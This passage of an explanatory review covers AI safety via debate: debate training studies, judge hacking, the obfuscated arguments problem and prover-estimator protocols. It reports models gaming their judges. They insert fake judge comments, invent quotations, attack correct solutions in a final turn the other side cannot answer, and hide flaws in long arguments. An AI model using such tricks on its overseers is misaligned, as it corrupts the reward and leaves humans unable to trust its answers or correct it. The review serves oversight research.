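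If the distance matters, the benefit could change as debaters improve, but there is little evidence on this. Kenton and colleagues found that stronger debaters helped judges, but much less than in the reading experiments. *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2* describes a simpler game in which two agents reveal parts of an image to a judge. As the agents grew more capable, the judge's accuracy fell under consultancy and held steady under debate. But debate was barely more accurate than combining the judge's own guesses from random parts of the image, which suggests that the opponent did little more than prevent the damage a lone adviser could do.

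The sharpest disagreement comes from the kind of question used. When the debaters are assigned two answers, one of them correct, a judge can safely assume that one side is right. That assumption badly misled judges in the February experiments, where both sides could be wrong. High accuracy in choosing between two answers therefore does not show that a judge would catch a model that gives a single, false answer.

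Turn order probably explains very little about when debate helps judges. Debate helped human judges both in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, where only the opening statements were simultaneous, and in the experiments by Khan and colleagues, where every turn was simultaneous. The failures in February and the mixed results with model judges also came from debates with simultaneous turns.

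## What happens when models are trained to win debates

The 2018 proposal for AI safety via debate was mainly about training models, with the judge's verdict as the reward. This should make models more truthful, unless exploiting the judge's mistakes is an easier way to win. In most of the experiments so far, however, the models were not trained on the outcomes of their debates.

### How a verdict becomes a reward

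In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and a program scores each attempt. The program adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. When the task is to win a debate, the judge provides the score. Usually one model plays both sides, which researchers call self-play, so its opponent improves as it does. The judge normally stays the same during training.

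In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind study from August 2026, a generator called Alice solves a mathematics problem and a critic called Bob argues that the solution is wrong. Alice and Bob are the same model with different prompts. A weaker model reads the exchange and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. If six votes favour Alice, her reward is 0.75 and Bob's is 0.25. Bob loses some reward for exceeding a word limit, and either player gets −1 for putting its private reasoning in the wrong format.

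For each problem, the program picks one turn to train. If it picks Alice's, Alice writes several solutions to the same problem and Bob criticises each one. This invented example has four solutions:

| Solution | Final answer | Votes for Alice | Reward | Difference from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | +0.375 |
| 2 | Wrong | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | +0.25 |
| 3 | Right | 3 of 8 | 0.375 | −0.125 |
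| 4 | Wrong | 0 of 8 | 0 | −0.5 |

A common training method makes solutions with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. Here, it would discourage the mistake in solution 4, but it would also favour a wrong solution (2) over a right one (3), because the program never checks solutions against an answer key.

To train Bob's turn, the program compares several critiques of the same solution. Bob gets a higher reward whenever the judge rejects the solution, even if it is correct.

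Developers would keep only Alice's first answer when deploying the model. In a blog post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the researchers compare Bob to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible regardless of the facts. They accept that Bob may lie, as long as Alice's answers end up correct and aligned with what people intended.

Judge hacking is when a model wins by exploiting a judge's systematic errors instead of by being right. It is a form of reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the intended task. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) shows that this can happen on a large scale without an opponent. Zhou trained Qwen3 models on school mathematics problems, using a model's own verdicts on the answers as the reward. The share of answers that passed rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed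 at 20%. By the end, at least 74% of answers were wrong but passed.

### Early evidence from a reading task

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael reported the first clear success with debate training. They trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to debate questions about stories that the judge could not read. Each debater defended an assigned answer in two rounds of simultaneous speeches. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo that the researchers had trained on human verdicts, gave the probability that each answer was correct, and each debater's reward was the probability for its own answer.

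At each turn, the debater wrote two speeches for the same side, and the program played out the rest of the debate from each one. If *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the average rewards that followed, training aimed for this preference between the speeches:

**preference for speech 1 = 1 / (1 + e^(−7(*r*₁ − *r*₂)))**

The target is a 67% preference for the first speech when the rewards are 0.7 and 0.6, and 98.5% when they are 0.9 and 0.3. The model therefore learns most from choices that made a large difference to the judge.

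The model's win rate against a mix of earlier and later versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%. When the trained model debated a copy of itself, the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, or about 17 of the 433 test questions. Consultants trained in a similar way also became more convincing, but the judge became no more accurate.

After training, the debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as before, while the consultants seemed to quote less and repeated themselves more. Debaters that did well with the training judge also did well with GPT-4o, which was not used in training (a correlation of 0.98). The correlation for consultants was only 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned to persuade the training judge in particular.

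Letting debaters answer each other seems to have mattered little. Across all stages of training, the judge was right 77% of the time after a debate and 75% after reading arguments from two consultants side by side, neither of whom had seen the other's case. One-round debates, which gave no chance to reply, were as useful as two-round debates. Arnesen and colleagues therefore attribute much of debate's advantage to showing the judge evidence for both answers. This leaves open whether training would help when debaters have no hidden text to quote.

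### Mathematics with a weaker judge

The August 2026 study addresses that question. The DeepMind researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about 67% of the test problems itself. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it. The researchers compared three kinds of training:

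- **Alice alone.** The judge reads the solution without a critique.
- **Debate.** The judge also reads Bob's critique.
- **Answer key.** Alice works alone, and a program rewards correct final answers. This serves as an approximate upper limit.

In the first two, the researchers used the answer key only to measure the results.

When Alice worked alone, the reward kept rising, but accuracy soon peaked and then fell. Alice learned to insert comments written as if by the judge or Bob. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained these comments, and by 60%, nearly all did. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

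The researchers measured hacking with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 when the judge's verdicts match the answer key perfectly and about 0 when they are no better than guesses. If the judge accepts *a* right answers and *b* wrong ones, and rejects *c* right answers and *d* wrong ones, then:

**MCC = (*ad* − *bc*) / √((*a* + *b*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)(*c* + *d*))**

For example, suppose that 70 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 65 of those and 10 of the 30 wrong ones, which gives an MCC of 0.63. If Alice then learns a trick that gets 25 of the wrong solutions accepted instead of 10, the acceptance rate rises from 75% to 90%. The reward improves even though the number of right solutions is still 70, while the MCC falls to 0.15.

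With Bob's critiques, the MCC held steady for much longer. Accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and did not collapse.

#### What "45% of the gap" means

The headline result uses a measure called performance gap recovered:

**gap recovered = (debate − Alice alone) / (answer key − Alice alone)**

Peak accuracy was 72.6% for Alice alone, 74.7% for debate and 77.3% with the answer key. Debate therefore recovered about 2.1 of the 4.7 points between Alice alone and the answer key, or about 45%.

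The gap recovered is a ratio of two small differences, so small errors can change it a lot. If the true figure for debate were 73.7%, the lower end of its 95% interval, the gap recovered would be only 23%. The upper limit also comes from a single training run, and the researchers acknowledge that they overstate the certainty of their results by treating repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

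The researchers consider it more important that accuracy stayed at its peak under debate. A developer without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy starts to fall, so cannot stop training at the right moment. However, the researchers trained the debaters at a quarter of the learning rate they used for Alice alone, and only about half of each batch trained Alice. Slower learning could itself delay hacking. It is a less likely explanation for the higher peak, but training Alice alone at the same reduced rate would help separate the effect of debate from that of slower learning.

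Other ways of helping the judge did not work. Showing it two solutions and asking for the better one led to faster hacking, and making Alice write in short numbered steps lowered accuracy. In preliminary tests, a critic that did not learn alongside Alice was no better than no critic, so the researchers concluded that training both was essential. In an earlier experiment, however, Gould and colleagues imitated training by generating many responses and keeping the best, and found that adding a critic helped but improving the critic added little.

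#### Why the critic needs a word limit

These results depended on limiting Bob's critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words. Without a limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate by exploiting the judge's preference for length. Accuracy collapsed, probably because Alice can learn only from differences in reward. If the judge rejects all four solutions in a group, they all score zero, and the rewards don't distinguish good solutions from bad ones.

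Bob also has an advantage because he can read Alice's solution before choosing the best line of attack, while Alice must write a solution that can withstand any critique. The researchers think judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless developers restrict the players.

One drawback of the word limit is that a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain. The limit also did not make Bob honest. One version of Bob's prompt described an "Honest Broker" who should confirm correct solutions. Bob often did so early in training, but later rarely conceded because the reward favoured attacking every solution. Bob pointed out some real gaps in the reasoning but also quibbled over wording, used bold type and capital letters, and told the judge that flaws were catastrophic.

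The researchers also trained Bob separately, using the answer key. Bob learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, but improved slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The judge may therefore limit what debate can achieve, even when the critic can tell whether a solution is right.

#### Weaker judges and dishonest instructions

To test a weaker judge, the researchers turned off its private reasoning and limited its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. Bob now invented quotations from Alice's solution, and the judge often believed them. Giving Alice a rebuttal raised the weakened judge's accuracy almost to that of the normal judge without a rebuttal. The normal judge had gained nothing from a rebuttal. However, the extra round did not make the debate more honest, because Alice's rebuttals also used capital letters and accusations.

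In another test, the prompt told Alice to give wrong answers. Accuracy started much lower but recovered to about the usual peak, because solving the problem earned reward more reliably than following the instruction. The researchers call this a mild test. A model that had learned to deceive during earlier training might not change so easily.

All these tests used problems with definite answers. The researchers want to use debate for tasks without an answer key, such as open-ended research, where they expect that a judge may find it harder to tell a sound argument from one that merely seems plausible.

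### Critics that wait for the final turn

Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2026 and had more trouble with the critic. A proposer solved a mathematics problem, a critic attacked the solution, and a judge decided whether to accept it. The proposer and critic were both copies of Qwen3-30B, and the judge was either the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B or another copy of Qwen3-30B.

The proposer's accuracy rose in every run. With the weak judge, debate did better than training the proposer alone, but not as well as training with the answer key. With the stronger judge, the methods gave similar results. Each method was run only once, so small differences between them could be due to chance.

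The critic meanwhile learned to condemn correct solutions in harsh language. In a longer debate that added a rebuttal and a final critique, it often said at first that the solution seemed correct and then attacked it in the last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. Many of these attacks were groundless. The weak judge increasingly rejected correct solutions, and the stronger judge did too, but more slowly.

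The proposer probably kept improving while the judge got worse because training compares solutions with one another. A correct solution that the judge rejects slightly less often than the others still gets an above-average reward. The proposer could keep improving this way until the critic wins every time, as Bob nearly did without a word limit.

Simultaneous final speeches would stop the critic from attacking when the proposer can't reply, but the critic would still be rewarded for getting correct solutions rejected. Wells and colleagues also suggest a large penalty when the proposer can show that a critique is spurious, though the judge would have to recognise that it is.

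*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* suggests that the problems partly explain the difference between the two studies. Wells and colleagues used an easier set, most of which Qwen3-30B could already solve, so they had to restrict the model's reasoning to leave room for improvement. The DeepMind experiments also used shorter critiques and a stronger judge than Llama 3.1 8B. Because the studies differ in so many ways, nobody knows yet which difference kept hacking under control.

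### Systematic errors and juries

Replacing the model judge with a person would not remove the problem. In the detective-story experiment by Liu and colleagues, rhetorical tricks swayed readers despite a bonus for identifying the culprit. The estimated effects of the four kinds of trick ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, though none was statistically significant on its own. If a trick had the average effect of 8.6 points during training, it would add almost 0.09 to a debater's average reward whether or not the debater was right, so the model would learn to use it.

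Carro and colleagues report a theoretical argument, made in 2026 by Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata, that systematic errors by a judge could let dishonest debaters win and that juries with diverse members might reduce the risk. The argument concerns recursive debate, in which the debaters keep narrowing their disagreement until they reach a claim simple enough for the judge to decide.

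A judge's average accuracy can be misleading in this kind of debate. Suppose a judge is wrong about only 1% of simple claims. The judge would almost always be right about a claim picked at random, but a dishonest debater can steer the dispute towards claims the judge gets wrong, and training rewards the debater for finding them. In an argument with 100 steps, if the errors are independent, there is a 63% chance that the judge would get at least one step wrong.

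If three judges each err on 10% of claims, independently of one another, their majority verdict is wrong on only 2.8%, compared with 10% if they all err on the same claims. Voudouris and colleagues therefore stress diversity among a jury's members. They leave open how a jury should use its members' confidence, whether the members should discuss the case, and whether a jury should include both people and models.

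The jury experiments by Carro and colleagues had mixed results. Their debaters argued for assigned statements and received no training, so the experiments did not test a jury under the pressure that worries Voudouris and colleagues. A debater trained against a jury might learn to look for mistakes that most jurors share.

Former competitors describe similar habits in human debate. One past champion, who has since experimented with AI debate, recalls speakers talking very fast and using stock phrases such as "structural reasons", often incorrectly, because judges rewarded them. Another former debater says policy debaters speak at about 300 words a minute, twice the speed of ordinary speech. These accounts are personal testimony, and nobody cited in them counted the phrases or compared speakers' speed with their results. Habits can also spread because coaches teach them or debaters copy past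 winners.

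## Whether human debate rules suit AI debate

Human debaters have spent decades trying to exploit judges, and competitions have changed their rules to stop them. AI researchers now have a similar problem, and former debaters disagree about whether borrowing those rules would be sensible, partly because in one theory of AI debate the debaters never give a complete speech.

### The proposal and the replies

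*Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues for borrowing rules from human debate. Its author, who did policy debate for three years at school, was responding to the experiment by Wells and colleagues in which a critic learned to save its attacks for the final turn. Policy debate already bans new arguments in the last four speeches. It also has fixed roles, and its cross-examination gives opponents time to expose bad citations and evasions.

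The author suggests giving each role to a separate model, which could learn the skills that role needs, and replacing preparation time with an allowance of private reasoning. The author admits that the plans policy debaters argue for are ridiculous, but values rules that people have refined over decades.

David Africa, who won the world's biggest debating tournament and chaired its final as a judge a year later, replied that human formats show more about how debate fails than about what it could achieve. He expects debates between heavily trained models to look very different from human ones. Researchers usually train models by self-play. Extra roles make self-play harder to analyse and may weaken it, so each one needs a good reason. Africa also worries that training a model to act like an aggressive debater could make it aggressive in other settings.

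Ethan Elasky, who ran the experiments on critics and weak judges, was a highly ranked school debater. Elasky says competition has removed nearly every rule from the most competitive American formats except the two sides, the speech times and the announced topic, which debaters often ignore. If so, decades of refinement have made these formats worse at settling the question they are supposed to address.

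All of this evidence is personal experience. The post proposed measuring a policy-style protocol against a simpler one, which would be better evidence, but nobody in the discussion had done it. Elasky also raises a theoretical objection: human debaters have to present their whole case, while AI debate is supposed to handle arguments too large for anyone to present in full.

### One path through a huge argument

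*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) illustrates AI debate with a choice of holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them has nothing to add that would change the judge's mind. They never list everything relevant to the choice. Alice loses if she switches to Hawaii, because Bali was still good enough to beat Alaska.

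The full case for an answer is like a tree, with a branch for every argument, reply and reply to a reply. A debate follows one path through the tree. If both debaters always make their best move, the end of that path gives the same answer as the whole tree.

For example, suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She has to split her total between the two halves of the range, and Bob chooses a half to challenge. They repeat this with that half until one number is left.

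| Alice's claim | How she splits it | True counts | Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 primes in 1–16 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 4 and 2 | 9–16 |
| 3 primes in 9–16 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 1 and 1 | 13–16 |
| 2 primes in 13–16 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 1 and 0 | 15–16 |
| 1 prime in 15–16 | 15 is prime, 16 is not | 0 and 0 | 15 |

The judge only has to check that each pair of numbers adds up and that 15 is 3 × 5. Alice could have put her mistake somewhere else, but if a total is wrong, at least one of its halves must be wrong too. If she had given the correct count, six, Bob would have had no false claim to challenge. Doubling the range adds only one round, so a debate about the primes up to a million takes about 20 rounds.

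To find out how far this method extends, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Alice wins a debate with perfect play if this statement is true:

**there is a first move for Alice such that, for every reply by Bob, there is a second move for Alice such that … the judge accepts**

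With a polynomial number of moves, statements of this form cover every question in the class PSPACE, which contains the yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is who wins a game of Go with a limited number of turns. A judge who could not work out the best moves can still count the score at the end.

This result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge always judges the final step correctly. Irving and colleagues present it as an analogy and say that only experiments can show whether debate works with real people and models.

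### What complete speeches can settle

Elasky's objection draws on a remark by Beth Barnes in the comments on *Debate update*, a 2020 post by Barnes and Christiano. A reader had suggested that each debater write out a full argument in language the judge could understand, and that the opponent could then quote any passage and demand support for it. Barnes agreed that this would work, but only for arguments short enough to write down. Debaters limited to polynomial time could then settle questions in the class MA, instead of the PSPACE questions researchers had hoped to settle.

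MA stands for Merlin–Arthur. Merlin is powerful but may lie, while Arthur has limited time and can toss coins to decide what to check. A yes-or-no problem is in MA if, whenever the answer is yes, Merlin can give a proof of polynomial length that Arthur will very probably accept, and whenever the answer is no, Arthur will very probably reject any proof Merlin offers. MA lies within PSPACE, and computer scientists expect it to be much smaller.

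A complete speech is like Merlin's proof in a Merlin-Arthur protocol, because it presents the whole argument at once. To support a claim about the primes up to 16, Alice could list them. Nobody could list the primes up to 2¹⁰⁰, but a debate that halves the range each round would need only 100 rounds.

Complete arguments do not have to take up much of the judge's time. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, analyse a debate in which Alice writes down the result of every step of a computation and Bob points to one that doesn't follow. If there are *s* steps, the judge needs to read at most:

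**log₂(*s*) + 3 bits**

A computation of about a million steps requires 20 bits to identify the step Bob named, one bit for Alice's result and two for the inputs to that step. The difficulty is that Alice has to write out a million steps and Bob has to find the mistake.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) presents protocols in which an honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against an opponent who uses exponentially many. The drawback is that debaters must write out the full argument. A model defending a piece of software, for example, would have to document every part thoroughly enough to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

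Barnes still thought written arguments were close to how people would run debate in practice. If the whole case fits into a few pages, the theory gives no reason to avoid complete speeches. Elasky's objection applies to larger problems, where a human supervisor most needs help.

### Cross-examination and paid rounds

In 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues tested debate by having people argue about physics puzzles (*Writeup*). One puzzle was whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. At first the debaters exchanged free text, up to 350 characters at a time. Dishonest debaters pretended not to understand questions and steered the discussion away from their weak points. Even very capable judges who spent about an hour on a debate could not reliably identify the right answer.

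The researchers then had debaters focus on one claim at a time, as in the prime-counting debate, but a dishonest debater could still exploit ambiguous terms. In a debate about an iceberg containing air, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but the water need not spill over. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase in displacement would make the water spill over, but the displacement does not increase. The debater could choose whichever meaning protected the step under attack.

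Their solution was a stronger form of cross-examination. The opponent questions a copy of the debater saved when it made the claim, before it could know which step the opponent would attack. If the copy answers consistently, an honest opponent attacks the step that is false under the meaning it gave. If the copy gives conflicting answers, the opponent shows them to the judge.

Cross-examination may suit models better than people because a program can save a model's state partway through a debate and question it later. This is impossible with people, so the human debaters had to go back and replay the debate when an answer surprised their opponent. The researchers found cross-examination promising in several examples but did not measure its effect on accuracy. In theory, if the debaters have unlimited computing power, it extends the questions debate can settle from PSPACE to the larger class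 NEXP, which includes questions whose shortest proofs are exponentially long.

Barnes and Christiano also required debaters to give up a small part of their score for further rounds, because a dishonest debater could otherwise keep returning to the same question. At the end of each round, both debaters say whether they will do this to continue. If only one agrees, that debater chooses the next claim. If both agree, the program randomly picks one of them to choose it, and if neither agrees, the debate ends.

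Elasky suggests these payments as a defense against a critic that makes a groundless attack in its last speech, since the other debater could buy another round to answer it. This would help only if the judge believed the answer. A high fee would discourage honest replies, and a low one would do little to stop a debate from dragging on.

They also replaced the single winner with a score for accuracy. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and an honest debater says so while a dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge picks whichever estimate is closer to the truth, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. A logarithmic score gives the honest debater 0.02 less than the other when the claim is true but 5.3 more when it is false, an average advantage of about 0.09. Training on the score therefore rewards debaters for reporting their actual uncertainty, which training on wins would penalize.

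### Flaws that nobody can find

None of these rules solved what Barnes and Christiano call the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can give a long argument that both sides know is wrong, even though neither of them can find the mistake.

A debater can argue for a false claim *F* by picking a statement *A* that seems equally likely to be true or false, then claiming both that *A* is true and that *A* implies *F*. Exactly one of these claims is false. If *A* is true, it cannot imply *F*, and if *A* is false, the first claim is wrong. With slightly more careful wording, the debater can split each claim again. After ten rounds, there are 1,024 small claims, only one of which is false. An honest opponent who has to challenge one at random will almost certainly choose a true one.

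The judge can't simply side with a debater who says there must be a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest debater can say the same about a long, correct argument.

Barnes ran into this problem while playing both sides of a debate about two pipes squirting water. The pipes had to squirt equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But an argument from Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, implied that one pipe would squirt further. Barnes was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not find the flaw.

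As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, dishonest debaters could construct such arguments for every physics question they were studying. This is worrying, although they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. Long honest arguments were also a problem, because a judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side on one of the final claims, which is hard for someone who doesn't know the subject.

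The problem of obfuscated arguments also weakens Elasky's theoretical objection to human formats. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if debaters are limited to polynomial time, people can trust only conclusions in the complexity class MA, even when the debate follows a tree. Complete speeches have the same limit. The tree keeps its advantage only if researchers can find a way to handle obfuscated arguments.

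### Putting probabilities on claims

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, offer a partial solution. Their protocol gives the debaters different jobs:

1. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true.
3. Alice picks one that she thinks Bob has misjudged, and says whether his estimate is too high or too low.
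4. They repeat the process with that claim until it is simple enough for a person to judge.

Alice gains if she is right about the direction of Bob's error and loses if she is wrong, and larger errors count for more. In each round except the last, the program also checks whether Bob's new estimates fit his earlier one, so he is penalized if he lies about the main claim and is then honest about the details.

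Suppose one of Alice's ten claims is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can give each claim a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably choose a true one, so Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the flaw this way again, his error shrinks to about 1 point. The older rules required Bob to find the flaw, but here he only has to show reasonable doubt about where it is, and Alice gains very little by hiding it.

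The guarantee requires that Alice can answer every smaller claim correctly when she is honest, and that Bob has somewhat more computing power than Alice and a strategy adapted to hers. The bound on Bob's work grows roughly eightfold with each extra claim in a round. Even when these conditions are met, the protocol rewards truth only on average, so it can fail on an individual question.

The most restrictive assumption is stability, which means that small errors in the smaller claims cannot have a large effect on the main one. If each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, then:

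**chance of getting the main claim wrong ≤ ρ × ε**

A low ρ means a stable argument. Suppose the main claim is that most studies support a drug, and two-thirds of the studies do. At least a sixth of all the studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, which gives a ρ of 4. For a proof with 100 steps that must all be correct, ρ is 100. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using computer-checked proofs for mathematical claims and debate for claims that rest on several pieces of evidence.

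A revised version in July 2026 corrected an error in the original proof's definition of stability. An honest Alice who has only unstable arguments may lose even though she is right. An honest Bob can still defeat a false argument on average, so the protocol favours safety over usefulness.

Barnes, responding to Brown-Cohen and Irving's earlier summary of the work, *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), praised the mathematics but did not think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Barnes doubted that the protocol solved the examples in the 2020 post, because arguments that fail if any step is wrong are not stable. The protocol's usefulness therefore depends on how many important questions have stable arguments, which nobody has measured.

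*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) replaced Bob's estimates with a simpler choice. He can object that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, or choose one of her claims to debate further. If Alice says that 50 of 99 papers support her, a single bad paper would overturn the majority, so Bob objects and wins. If she says that two-thirds support her when the majority is actually against her, at least a quarter of the papers she relies on don't support her, so Bob has at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding one by picking from them at random.

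If the argument had three such levels, with 99 smaller claims under each claim, there would be about 970,000 claims at the bottom. Bob would still have at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing the lie in a single debate, and a 95% chance of exposing it at least once in about 190 debates.

This protocol works for each individual question, and an honest debater does not have to adapt to the opponent's strategy, but the protocol still requires stable arguments. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better on the same problems without further assumptions about human judgement, so cleverer rules alone will not remove the limit.

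The only attempt to train models in this type of debate had little success. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small Llama models as prover and estimator on questions about long texts. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover hardly changed. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the theory's incentives and the way models learn, but they also list small models and shallow debates among the limitations. Their experiment shows that the protocol is hard to train, but they did not test hidden flaws, so it remains unknown whether the protocol would stop a capable model from obfuscating.

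### Which human rules still make sense

Oxford motions are often about values, and no simple fact at the end of a chain of arguments could settle a motion like whether the House would give up on the ideal of true love. A reader of *Writeup* raised the similar problem that people can stop arguing about whether viruses are alive once they see that the definition is vague, but someone deciding between two actions still has to pick one.

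AI debate cannot avoid questions that involve values. Irving and colleagues' examples include where to go on holiday and whether to interview a job applicant. Their theory counts the judge's answer to a small enough question as correct, even when it involves values. A speaker at the Oxford Union can succeed by winning votes with a joke, but oversight needs a reliable answer, and a joke that changes the judge's answer makes it less reliable.

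A swing in the vote can't determine which answer to accept, and a supervisor should be free to use relevant expertise, which British Parliamentary judges have to set aside.

Policy debate treats an unanswered argument as conceded. This makes sense if a competent opponent could have answered the argument, but it is dangerous in AI debate, where an obfuscated argument may go unanswered because nobody can find the flaw. British Parliamentary debate has no such rule, so it is the safer model in this respect.

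Cross-examination is worth keeping, especially when debaters can question saved copies of each other. The requirement to quote evidence word for word is also worth keeping, because a program can check quotations. The ban on late arguments makes sense when debaters give complete speeches. Elasky suggests that debaters should put every argument in their first speech unless it responds directly to something new. Debaters who follow a tree of claims need this rule less, because they already have to stick to one claim at a time.

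The burden of proof, which falls on the affirmative team in policy debate, may be the most useful rule to borrow. In prover-estimator debate, Alice has to support her claim with a stable argument, and she gains almost nothing if neither side can find the flaw. This gives the debaters unequal roles. Africa warned that such roles would make self-play harder to analyse, but these have the kind of justification Africa asked for, since they stop a dishonest debater from winning just because nobody can find the mistake.
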